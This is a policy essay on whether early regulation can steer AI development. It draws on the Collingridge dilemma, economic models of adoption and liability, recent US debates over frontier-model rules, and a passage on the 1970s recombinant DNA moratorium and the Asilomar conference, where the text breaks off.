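# Whether early policy can steer the development of AI, and what getting it right would require

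## What it would mean to steer AI early

AI policy is the body of laws, public spending and official pressure through which governments influence how companies and researchers develop AI and how people use it. Much of it deals with products already on the market, such as hiring software that discriminates. Some advocates of AI policy also claim that governments can change the course of the technology itself, and that this is easiest while the technology is young. A policy steers AI if it changes which systems are built, how fast, by whom or under what safeguards, compared with what would have happened without it. For example, a law that makes a company test a model for two months before release does not steer AI if the company had already planned to do so.

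Early policy is a public decision made before anyone knows a technology's main harms, and before firms, users and infrastructure depend on one form of it. A limit on lead in petrol would have been early policy in 1908, when nobody sold leaded fuel, but not decades later, when the bans came.

### What governments can act on

To make a large AI model, a developer first buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips. It then trains the model by running an enormous calculation over text, images and other data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. When the developer releases the model, it may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it may publish the weights so that anyone can copy and run the model. Businesses and individuals then use it.

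Policy can act at each of these stages. Chip supply is the most concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. At the training stage, a compute threshold applies a rule to models based on the amount of calculation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). At release, a transparency law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but doesn't set a required level of safety, while pre-release approval keeps a model off the market until a public authority or licensed assessor has cleared it. Rules on use govern what people do with a model rather than the model itself. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), the European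 Union's AI Act puts stricter requirements on AI in employment, healthcare and education.

Liability law, which determines who pays for damage, works more indirectly, by changing what carelessness costs a firm. Chesterman (2023), in *When to Regulate AI*, gives the example of self-driving cars, where responsibility for accidents is moving from the driver to the manufacturer. Governments also fund research and can attach conditions to the money. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, counts this among the strongest controls available and cites the US government's halt on funding for experiments that sought to make lethal influenza viruses spread among mammals.

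That last control is weak in AI because public laboratories build so few of the models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the data that Stanford HAI used, 87 came from industry and one from academia. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States produced 50 and China 30. The web edition of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, which is almost the same ratio.

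"Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", which refers to models at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis in late October 2026: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 53 each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These five models came from just four companies. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, concludes that a few private firms make many of the decisions that matter most, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic supplies and the firms themselves. Steering AI therefore mostly means changing the decisions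 of a few companies from outside.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar at Aston University, gave the classic account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms exist or are coming and are able to change the technology, but these two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

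Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed or used, but nobody could foresee smog, lead in petrol or how driving would reshape social life. Chesterman notes that a British Royal Commission had studied the risks of motor vehicles in 1906, and that its chief worry was the dust they threw up.

A technology becomes harder to change as other things are built around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and later economists described much the same process as path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recount an example from his book. Electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to plentiful power, demand rises as forecast, and a decentralised or more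 efficient system looks like the riskier choice from then on. Parson stresses the politics of this process, as the people who profit from a technology organise to defend it.

Path dependence makes it harder to change course, whereas irreversibility is the chance that nobody can undo a use or release at all once it proves harmful. Published model weights are the clearest example in AI. Since November 2026, anyone has been able to download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from the sharing site Hugging Face. If someone discovered a serious danger in it next year, Moonshot could take the files down but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

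Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of ability, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. These lags are in overall scores, and a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or slower. Still, they suggest that a government that learns of a new ability from a closed model may have only a few months before an open-weight model, which no one can withdraw, has it too.

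### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought control could succeed despite the dilemma, though writers on AI often cite it as if it proved that control must fail. He considered one common response, better forecasting, hopeless. A forecaster who attaches probabilities to outcomes needs to know what the outcomes could be, and nobody knows that early in a technology's life. So he worked on the other half of the problem, which is how to keep a technology changeable until people know what its effects are.

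Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In Croy's account, these are decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does little damage and can be repaired at little expense. In practice that means taking small steps, monitoring closely, keeping several options open and learning by trial and error. It also means distrusting projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling list these as the warning signs Collingridge drew from studying high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

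By these signs, AI is a mixed case. A company can quickly retrain or restrict a model on its own servers, and a regulator can rewrite a reporting rule. The chips and data centres that models run on look much more like the nuclear power stations that worried Collingridge. Published weights fail his test altogether, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Collingridge acknowledged that keeping a technology flexible usually means spending more money or accepting worse performance. Croy objects that nobody can tell in advance how much flexibility to build in. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. The later mistakes might also prove trivial, in which case the money would have been wasted. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs some of the prediction he rejected. Croy's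 own proposal is more modest and seems right. Knowledge of a technology grows gradually, and while there is little of it, at least some of the options under development should be correctable. Genus and Stirling also object that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems that call for large and urgent change, such as climate change. The same difficulty arises for anyone who expects AI to advance very fast.

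The historical record is better than the dilemma would suggest. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that governments managed many technological risks well. In some cases the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as with most pollutants. In others, such as civil aviation, knowledge was poor but control was strong, with a limited number of facilities, competent operators, many layers of backup, and broad agreement that accidents would be terrible. The hard cases included harms whose mechanism nobody had identified, and risks that depended on how people chose to use a general-purpose tool.

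Parson put AI in a further group of hard cases, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. A rule based on the name is likely to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and developers can avoid a fixed boundary by making small technical changes. Parson made this judgement in 2016, and frontier models have since given regulators a more definite target. Regulating a few companies with huge data centres is closer to the aviation case than regulating "AI" in general, at least until someone publishes the models' weights.

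### Disagreement about good outcomes

Croy also observes that people develop a technology to achieve something, not for the sake of flexibility. People want different things from AI. Those who fear that a system could escape human control, or help a small group make a biological weapon, put avoiding catastrophe first and will accept slower progress. Others care most about economic growth and the cures and inventions that might come with it, about civil liberties, about jobs, or about keeping power over AI out of a few hands.

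One policy can serve some of these aims and damage others. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would prevent releases that nobody can take back. It would also leave every user dependent on the few companies that run closed models, and a government that wanted to read people's conversations with AI would know which companies to approach. A rule that slows automation may protect jobs for some years but reduce growth.

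Governments differ along the same lines. Chesterman describes an American approach that leans towards markets, a European one that gives priority to human rights, and a Chinese one in which state sovereignty is a driving concern. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. Eguiluz and colleagues reply that regulation and innovation go together, but this is partly true by definition, since they count only responsible innovation as innovation. A reader who values growth above the rights they want to protect has no reason to accept that definition.

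More knowledge would narrow these disputes without ending them. Chesterman accepts that autonomous weapons may one day obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. But the case for keeping them from decisions to kill rests on the belief that a human must answer for such a choice, which accident statistics cannot confirm or refute. The Collingridge dilemma treats harm as a fact that becomes known over time, but some claims of harm from AI are judgements about what matters. Similarly, a claim that a policy "worked" is incomplete without stating the purpose it worked for.

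### Five questions to ask of a policy

Whether a policy steered a technology is a separate matter from whether one likes the direction. Five questions help to find out:

1. What was still open when the government decided?
2. What did people know at the time?
3. What changed, compared with the likely alternative?
4. Did the policy last, and did officials adjust it as they learned?
5. What obstructed it?

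We can place a case between the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma by asking what people knew at the time and what they could still change. A decision can look foresighted only because we know how things turned out, or it can come so late that it only confirms what firms have already done.

Making a policy durable can make it harder to adjust. A policy may change little if the next government repeals it, but one that lasts can do harm if nobody updates it. Chesterman cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, an early computer crime law that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

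One obstacle that recurs in arguments about AI is the lack of a policy window, a period, often short, when a political system is able and willing to pass a given measure. The drug thalidomide opened such a window when it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. The United States then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required rigorous trials of new drugs. Chesterman thinks that major change in international institutions generally needs a crisis of this kind, though he grants that the treaty to protect the ozone layer came quickly. If he is right, early policy is difficult because the event that makes a law possible is often the harm the law was meant to prevent.

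The other is a shortage of state capacity, the staff, expertise, legal powers and information that a government needs to regulate competently. For example, an agency lacks state capacity if it has the legal right to inspect a model but no engineer who can do it. Information is also scarce. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Legislators also rely on the industry for advice. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on the same survey, notes that the industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the presence of neutral academics has fallen sharply. Such reliance can be the start of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern, though it does not amount to capture yet. The survey also found that only 31%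 of Americans trust their government to regulate AI properly.

The hardest thing to establish is how the outcome differed from what would probably have happened without the policy, because that alternative never happened. The usual substitute, comparing before and after, can mislead badly. Eguiluz and colleagues point out that in 1959 about one North American flight in 25,000 ended in a fatal accident, against about 1 in 29 million in recent years in the United States or the European Union, and they credit regulation. Regulation surely helped, but engines and instruments improved over the same decades, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, so the rules' share of the thousandfold gain is unknown.

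It is even harder to tell whether policy has prevented a rare catastrophe. Before two large particle colliders began work, a few experts feared that the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others assessed the risk, and the experiments went ahead without disaster. Parson admits that this outcome is equally consistent with responsible management and with "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". Similarly, if a decade passed without a catastrophe after an AI safety law, it would be unclear whether the law had prevented one.

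Comparing countries, where possible, gives better evidence of a policy's effect. When the United States restricted stem-cell research in 2001, other countries did not, and American researchers fell behind them. The restriction evidently changed who did the research, but it may have had much less effect on whether the research got done, because it could continue elsewhere. Such comparisons are even harder for frontier AI, because the same few companies sell the same models in many countries, and a rule in one large market can change what they build for all the others.

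## The argument for acting now, and when it fails

People who want governments to act on AI soon tend to rely on the same four premises, whether or not they spell them out:

1. Important choices about AI are still open.
2. These choices will harden as firms, users and infrastructure come to depend on one form of AI.
3. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for a danger to appear will not be ready for it.
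4. Some harms are permanent, so correcting mistakes afterwards is not enough.

The conclusion also requires that officials already know enough to write a rule that does more good than harm, though advocates rarely state this premise. Without it, the other four premises show that delay is harmful, but not that any particular law is better than waiting.

Opponents dispute different parts of this argument. A government worried about foreign rivals may deny that the choice is open, since another country can build what it forbids. People who expect a scare to change voters' minds deny that options only shrink with time. Those who trust the courts reply that judges can already make firms pay for damage, so nobody has to wait for a new agency. Some economists question whether the harms are permanent. Many people, including the head of a leading AI company, have doubted that anyone knew what to put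 in the rules.

Both camps also see value in waiting. Advocates of caution want to delay the technology until people understand it, while critics of regulation want to delay the rules. A climate-policy exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines the case for delaying policy. A planner can cut emissions now or wait until scientists know how strongly the climate responds. Waiting saves money in proportion to the uncertainty it removes, but a large enough penalty for irreversible damage outweighs the saving. Waiting can therefore be right when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is right when learning is slow and tipping points come quickly. Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these situations it resembles.

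### A model of when to adopt

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask when a society should start using a new technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a disaster will strike at an unknown date and reveal that it has many harmful uses. Every sector still using it then suffers damage each year, and the better the technology, the greater the damage. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but some are stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it is clear that chatbots harm learning. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming.

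A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQN − QO > μλη[QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| QO, QN | Quality of the old and the new technology | 1 and 1.5 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector; αQN is its yearly output there | 1 |
| δ | Damage after a disaster; δQN is the yearly damage in the sector | 2 |
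| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of each technology | 2% and 4% |
| ρ | Discount rate, or how much less people value output for each year they must wait for it | 5% |
| μ | Chance, as people now see it, that a disaster is coming | to be found |
| λ | Yearly rate at which a disaster arrives, if one is coming | 0.1 (ten years on average) |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot go back | 0.5 |

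The left side of the formula is what the sector gains this year by switching, which is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in the example. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The square brackets hold the loss from being stuck, which has two parts. The sector loses the old technology's output forever, which is worth 1/0.03, or about 33, today. It also keeps using a technology that produces 1.5 a year but does damage of 3. That net loss of 1.5 a year, growing at 4%, is worth 1.5/0.01, or 150. The two parts add up to about 183, and multiplying by λ and η gives about 9.2. The sector should therefore adopt only when 0.5 is more than 9.2 times μ, which means waiting until people put the chance of disaster below about 5.5%.

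The bar is so low because a sector that waits a year gives up only that year's 0.5 and can still adopt the next year, whereas a sector that gets stuck loses for ever. This also explains a surprising result of the model, that a faster-growing technology calls for more caution. If gN is 4.5% instead of 4%, a stuck sector's future losses double to 300 and the bar drops to 3%.

In this model, the argument for caution depends almost entirely on the premise that some harms are permanent. If the chance of getting stuck with the technology is 5% instead of 50%, the chance of disaster needed to justify waiting rises to about 54.5%, so adoption is right even if people put the chance of disaster at 20%. If every sector could always go back, even a certain disaster would be no reason to wait, because everyone would drop the technology as soon as the disaster struck.

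If people start out putting the chance of disaster at 20%, then with the values in the table they would reach the bar after about eleven years without a disaster. Over that time their estimate of the risk falls, and the bar rises as the new technology pulls ahead. With the faster growth rate, the wait is about fifteen years. A private firm would not wait like this, because it counts only the damage that falls on itself. If half the damage falls on other people, the firm adopts whenever the chance of disaster is below 30%, so at 20% it adopts at once. Here the model does support early policy, because a rule that comes after firms have adopted is too late for the sectors that cannot go back.

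In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a tax on use, set separately for each sector, would make firms wait exactly as long as they should, but the government would need to know the damages in every sector. A single tax for all sectors delays adoption without changing which sectors adopt first, which is a problem if the sectors that do the most harm to others suffer little themselves. Disinformation on social media might be such a case, since it could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. In such cases, the government can do better by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low and leaving the others free to use it.

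With their own values, which included a 20% starting chance of disaster and damages of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption took about 40 years when the new technology grew at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it grew at 3.8%. These figures are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the small gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. In the worked example, growth of 2.5% would put the bar at almost 11%, twice as high as with growth of 4%. The formula breaks down if the technology grows faster than the discount rate, which is roughly what the greatest enthusiasts for AI expect. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also showed that faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the damage is large. When the damage is smaller than the output the technology brings, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. They ask readers to interpret their conclusions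 with caution and admit to "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values.

The model also covers how a technology is used but leaves out how it is invented. In the model, the new technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the government does. The model can therefore support keeping AI out of certain sectors for a time, but it can't be used to judge whether a pause in training new AI systems would be worthwhile.

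### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous by waiting, even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people can discover a harm only through use. His model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to find out whether it is harmful before the second.

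A small example shows how much it matters whether people can learn from using AI and reverse course. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and people value the second period at nine-tenths of the first. If they can learn nothing, they should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 25%. If they learn through use and can reverse course, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. At 30%, they expect to lose 0.2 in the first period. But they will then know whether AI is harmful and can drop it if so, which makes the expected gain from the second period 0.63 after discounting.

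When adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning depends on how likely harm seems at the start. With the same numbers, a society that puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI fully if it could learn nothing, but should limit use to about 69% of full scale because it can learn. At 27%, it would not adopt AI at all without learning, but should use it at a little under half of full scale to learn whether it is harmful. The next table gives Gans's general results for how the ability to learn changes the best level of use in the first period.

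| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Harms appear only in use | Faster | Slower if the benefits look likely to exceed the harms, otherwise faster |
| Laboratories can find harms without wider use | No change | Slower if the benefits look likely to exceed the harms, otherwise no change |

Gans challenges the unstated premise about knowledge. If a harm shows up only in use, holding AI back keeps officials ignorant for longer and does not improve their rules. The strength of this reply depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, but thinks it works badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A generative model may demoralise students at first and later give them better ways to learn, and no laboratory could show both effects. But before releasing a model, a developer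 can test whether it helps people break into computers. The dangers that most worry advocates of early action can largely be tested for in this way, so the case for learning about them through wide release is weak.

Reversibility also matters, and Gans's view of it moves him away from his most permissive case. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) expects the unintended consequences of AI to be difficult to reverse. He still opposes a pause, but he recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit them.

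Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, worked out a policy along these lines. A regulator decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must first try it on a limited group. After the trial, the regulator approves a wider release or has the system withdrawn. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax generally does not. Developers tend to be more optimistic about the risks than everyone else, and a regulator cannot see what they believe, so it cannot set a tax that will lead them to the right decision. But a small group of cooperative users may never try the rare misuse that does the most damage, and the scheme needs a regulator skilled enough to judge the results. The premise about institutions applies here too, because someone has to build that regulator before the system that needs testing arrives.

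### Making firms pay afterwards

Another reply is that governments need not set rules in advance if firms have to pay for the harm they cause. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares four policies for two rival technologies, at least one of which has been found to be harmful: banning research on the harmful technology, banning its use, taxing its use, or relying on liability.

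A ban on research does worst, because it stops improvements while people go on using the harmful version. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use, because people can still adopt a later version if its benefits outweigh the harm. Liability does at least as well as a tax. The tax applies only to the technology already known to be harmful, but liability also makes firms consider harms from the alternative that nobody, including the government, has discovered yet. This answers much of the objection that officials know too little.

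This ranking holds for moderate harms, which a big enough improvement in the technology could outweigh. For greater harms, Gans finds a stronger case for prohibition. Liability is also limited because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. Liability still comes out ahead when Gans includes a version of this limit, but his model does not cover a disaster that costs many times what the company is worth. A company has little more to fear from a disaster of that size than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. Liability therefore suits most ordinary harms but is weakest for the catastrophes that advocates of early action usually have in mind.

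Liability law is not really a reason to wait, because firms need to know beforehand who will have to pay for which harms. If it is unclear whether the developer of a model or the business using it is responsible, a legislature has to settle that early.

### The growing power of the industry

Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) argues that adoption starts out reversible and becomes less so as the industry gains political power. He agrees that people learn about AI mainly by using it, but wider use also makes the industry larger and richer. By the time officials know the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

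Money gives an industry influence, but so do employing many voters, having the public's sympathy, and having workers and customers who live where elections are close. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the US elections of 2024. His chapter doesn't measure the AI industry's influence. The growing share of industry witnesses at congressional hearings fits his account, but it doesn't show that they got what they wanted.

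Callander also gives a political reason why early choices become difficult to change. The first firms in a market gain influence first and can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. Later firms then do best to copy the leaders' approach, because a firm with a very different one could face rules that work against it. Other approaches remain unexplored, even if they would have been safer. Something similar has happened without lobbying. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans recounts that the US military chose light-water reactors for its nuclear submarines. Private companies then developed the same design for power stations, although heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer.

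Callander's account supports the premise that choices will become hard to change, but it also makes some early laws look dangerous. A detailed standard written this year would draw on the expertise of the few companies that now lead, and could lock in their approach. He proposes two remedies that avoid this. The first is to give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong enough to choose a friendlier regulator. The second is to shape the industry so that the firms with the most money don't also have the most jobs and public sympathy. A government could do either before it knows the right safety rules. Callander admits that the industry could capture the agency, but he thinks this is less likely with a new agency dedicated to AI than with an old one.

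### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a rival country. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, a single planner decides for the whole economy, and waiting a year forfeits only that year's gain. A country that waits while others go ahead could also lose markets or military strength, and might still be hit by a disaster caused by another country's AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the result of this rivalry as a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments all profess support for responsible AI, but each weakens its rules at home and avoids firm commitments abroad to stay ahead.

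This is the most serious objection to the premise that choices are still open, but it applies less to harms that stay close to where people use the technology, and the case for acting alone is strongest there. If chatbots damage learning, a country that keeps them out of its schools protects its own pupils whatever its rivals do. But a ban in one country does little to stop terrorists from using an AI system to make a biological weapon if the same system is available from another.

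The models also treat the technology as hard to reverse and policy as easy to change. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax changes continuously with people's beliefs about the danger, which no legislature could manage. Laws also become hard to change, as the American computer crime act of 1984 did, and firms that have adapted to a bad early rule can end up defending it. A full account would weigh the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology against the risk of being stuck with a harmful law.

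Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they assume people are neutral toward risk, and that a society that dreads catastrophe would wait longer than their formula implies. They also acknowledge that early use might itself make a disaster more likely. But if rules or other safeguards can prevent misuse, faster adoption can become the better choice, which gives advocates of rapid progress a reason to want some regulation early.

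### Eighteen months to act

The argument for acting now is easier to test when it has a deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, saying the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". The company pointed to how quickly models were improving. On a test of real-world programming problems, the best score had risen from 2% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of a test of graduate-level science, it had risen from 39% to 77%, close to the 81% that human experts scored. Anthropic had warned a year earlier that models might pose real risks within two to three years, by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it now thought those risks were much closer.

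Anthropic's proposal was fairly modest. Companies would publish their safety plans and the results of their risk tests, someone would be able to check these statements, and the law would reward stronger safeguards. Anthropic preferred a federal law but accepted state laws as a backstop because it feared Congress would be too slow.

The eighteen months ran out in April 2026. By then California and New York had passed transparency laws, but Congress had not passed a binding law on the safety of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act was already law when Anthropic wrote. Also in April, Anthropic restricted the release of its new model, Claude Mythos, to learn about the risks before making it widely available. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model had shown frontier AI to be a real danger to the financial sector,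 critical infrastructure and national security. The forecast about cyberattacks was therefore right about the kind of risk and roughly when it would come. The biological risk had not clearly arrived, and Amodei wrote only that it "may soon follow".

It is harder to say whether a window closed. A dangerous ability did appear before any federal law dealt with it, and a decision by the company that had built the model protected the public. In that sense the chance to prevent the risk by law had gone, at least in the United States. But governments could still act. Two months after the deadline, Amodei described "a unique window of opportunity" and policymakers who were unusually open to bold measures. The time before a danger arrives is not always the time when politicians are willing to pass a law, and in this case they became willing just as the danger arrived. Anthropic had not said in advance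 what a closed window would look like, so nobody can show that its warning was wrong.

### Was it too early?

In December 2024, shortly after Anthropic set its deadline, the policy researcher Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that campaigners had already tried to do too much. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had opened a policy window, he wrote, but it was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". California's main safety bill, SB 1047, had failed and left behind an organised opposition. President Biden's executive order on AI looked unlikely to last. The EU had passed its AI Act but used up much political goodwill doing so.

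Leicht thinks that regulating dangers before they exist causes two problems. First, it damages campaigners' credibility. To win support for strict rules, they must describe vivid threats, which politicians remember long after forgetting the qualifications. He says some officials came away from warnings about AI-designed pathogens thinking the danger was more urgent than it was, and trusted the campaigners less when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Second, such laws bring paperwork at once and benefits only later, if at all, which makes them unpopular and easy to attack.

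Leicht's alternative was to build institutions. The AI safety institutes that several governments had set up to test models gained expertise and respect, and met much less resistance than binding rules did. He accepts that institutions take years to build, but disputes that options only shrink over time. He thinks campaigners could have waited for the risks to become tangible, with a trusted institute ready to advise at the next opportunity for policy. Similarly, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause in AI development can be worth more than an earlier one.

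Events since then have mostly supported Leicht's argument. A tangible risk appeared as a warning rather than a catastrophe, and politicians became more willing to act. He was probably too gloomy about the early campaigns, since California and New York passed weaker laws within about a year. They might have done so without the fight over SB 1047, but that fight had at least made legislators familiar with the subject. Leicht says his advice would fail if AI became dangerous in a sudden jump, with no warning on a smaller scale. In that case, the first window may be the only one, and campaigners should have pushed harder. One well-timed warning about cyberattacks is not good evidence that other dangers will also be preceded by warnings.

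Amodei, writing from inside the industry, reached a similar conclusion about early rules. Looking back at 2023 and 2024, he saw a high risk that laws written then would have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important dangers. He bases this on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. When the company set requirements for future models, he says, those that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort of complying, while some of the biggest risks were left out. Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

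The 95% is an impression, not a measurement, and Amodei runs a company that such laws would have bound. Still, it is a rare first-hand report on how well experts predicted what they would need to regulate, and it counts against the premise that officials knew enough. It counts much less against transparency laws, which require little foresight and produce the knowledge that later rules need. Amodei defends them on these grounds, and now wants more binding rules because he thinks the risks have become clear. He also worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology. So in his account it was too early for strict rules in 2024 and late for them by 2026, which would have given a legislature very little time to pass them at the right moment.

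The latest of these claims comes from OpenAI's head of global affairs. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September that the window was open "for now" and that Congress should pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. OpenAI's own behaviour is some evidence that the window was open. That day it endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and gave the recent jump in AI abilities as the reason. An industry that Callander expected to resist regulation was asking for it, though a leading firm may also want to help write the rules that its later competitors must follow. Lehane argues for hurrying because abilities may outpace the institutions meant to govern them, but the only deadline he gives is the end of the congressional session.

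## Genetic engineering: rules made before any harm was seen

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from two different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it each time they divided. The technique could make insulin cheap and give biologists a new way to study genes. But some of the people who had developed it were worried, and in 1974 they asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. Nobody had fallen ill, and no industry yet depended on the technique. The rules that followed were early policy, made at the stage of the Collingridge dilemma when a technology is easy to change but little is known about its effects.

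### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial DNA with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his graduate students, Janet Mertz, told a summer course that she meant to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object that such bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

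Over the next two years the technique became much easier. Mertz found that a newly discovered enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces it has cut will join. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. When Boyer described this work at a conference in June 1973, the scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge.

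In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to draw up guidelines, and it called an international meeting for early 1975. The committee could not enforce any of these requests. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed the moratorium, although some scientists disagreed with it.

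About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a day-by-day account. Fredrickson directed the NIH for most of the controversy, so he is well informed but not neutral. He recalls that when one panel proposed detailed restrictions, a British expert on epidemics asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted they had too little experience. The same day Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for biological containment, which meant designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. By the next morning a group of scientists had designed a safer virus on paper.

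On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might have to pay if someone fell ill, and one of them suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and by lunchtime the next day the meeting had accepted it with four or five votes against. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the call for the moratorium, was among those who voted against it. The following day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

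### Matching containment to risk

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles the conference agreed on. Scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH issued full guidelines on this basis in June 1976. The guidelines classed experiments by estimated hazard and set a level of physical containment for each class, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory. Biological containment, using strains unlikely to spread to humans, provided a further barrier.

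One of the Asilomar panels gave its highest hazard rating to experiments that copied random fragments of an animal's DNA. It was especially wary of mammalian DNA, which seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. Few laboratories had the high-containment facilities that a high rating called for, so the rating could stop a project.

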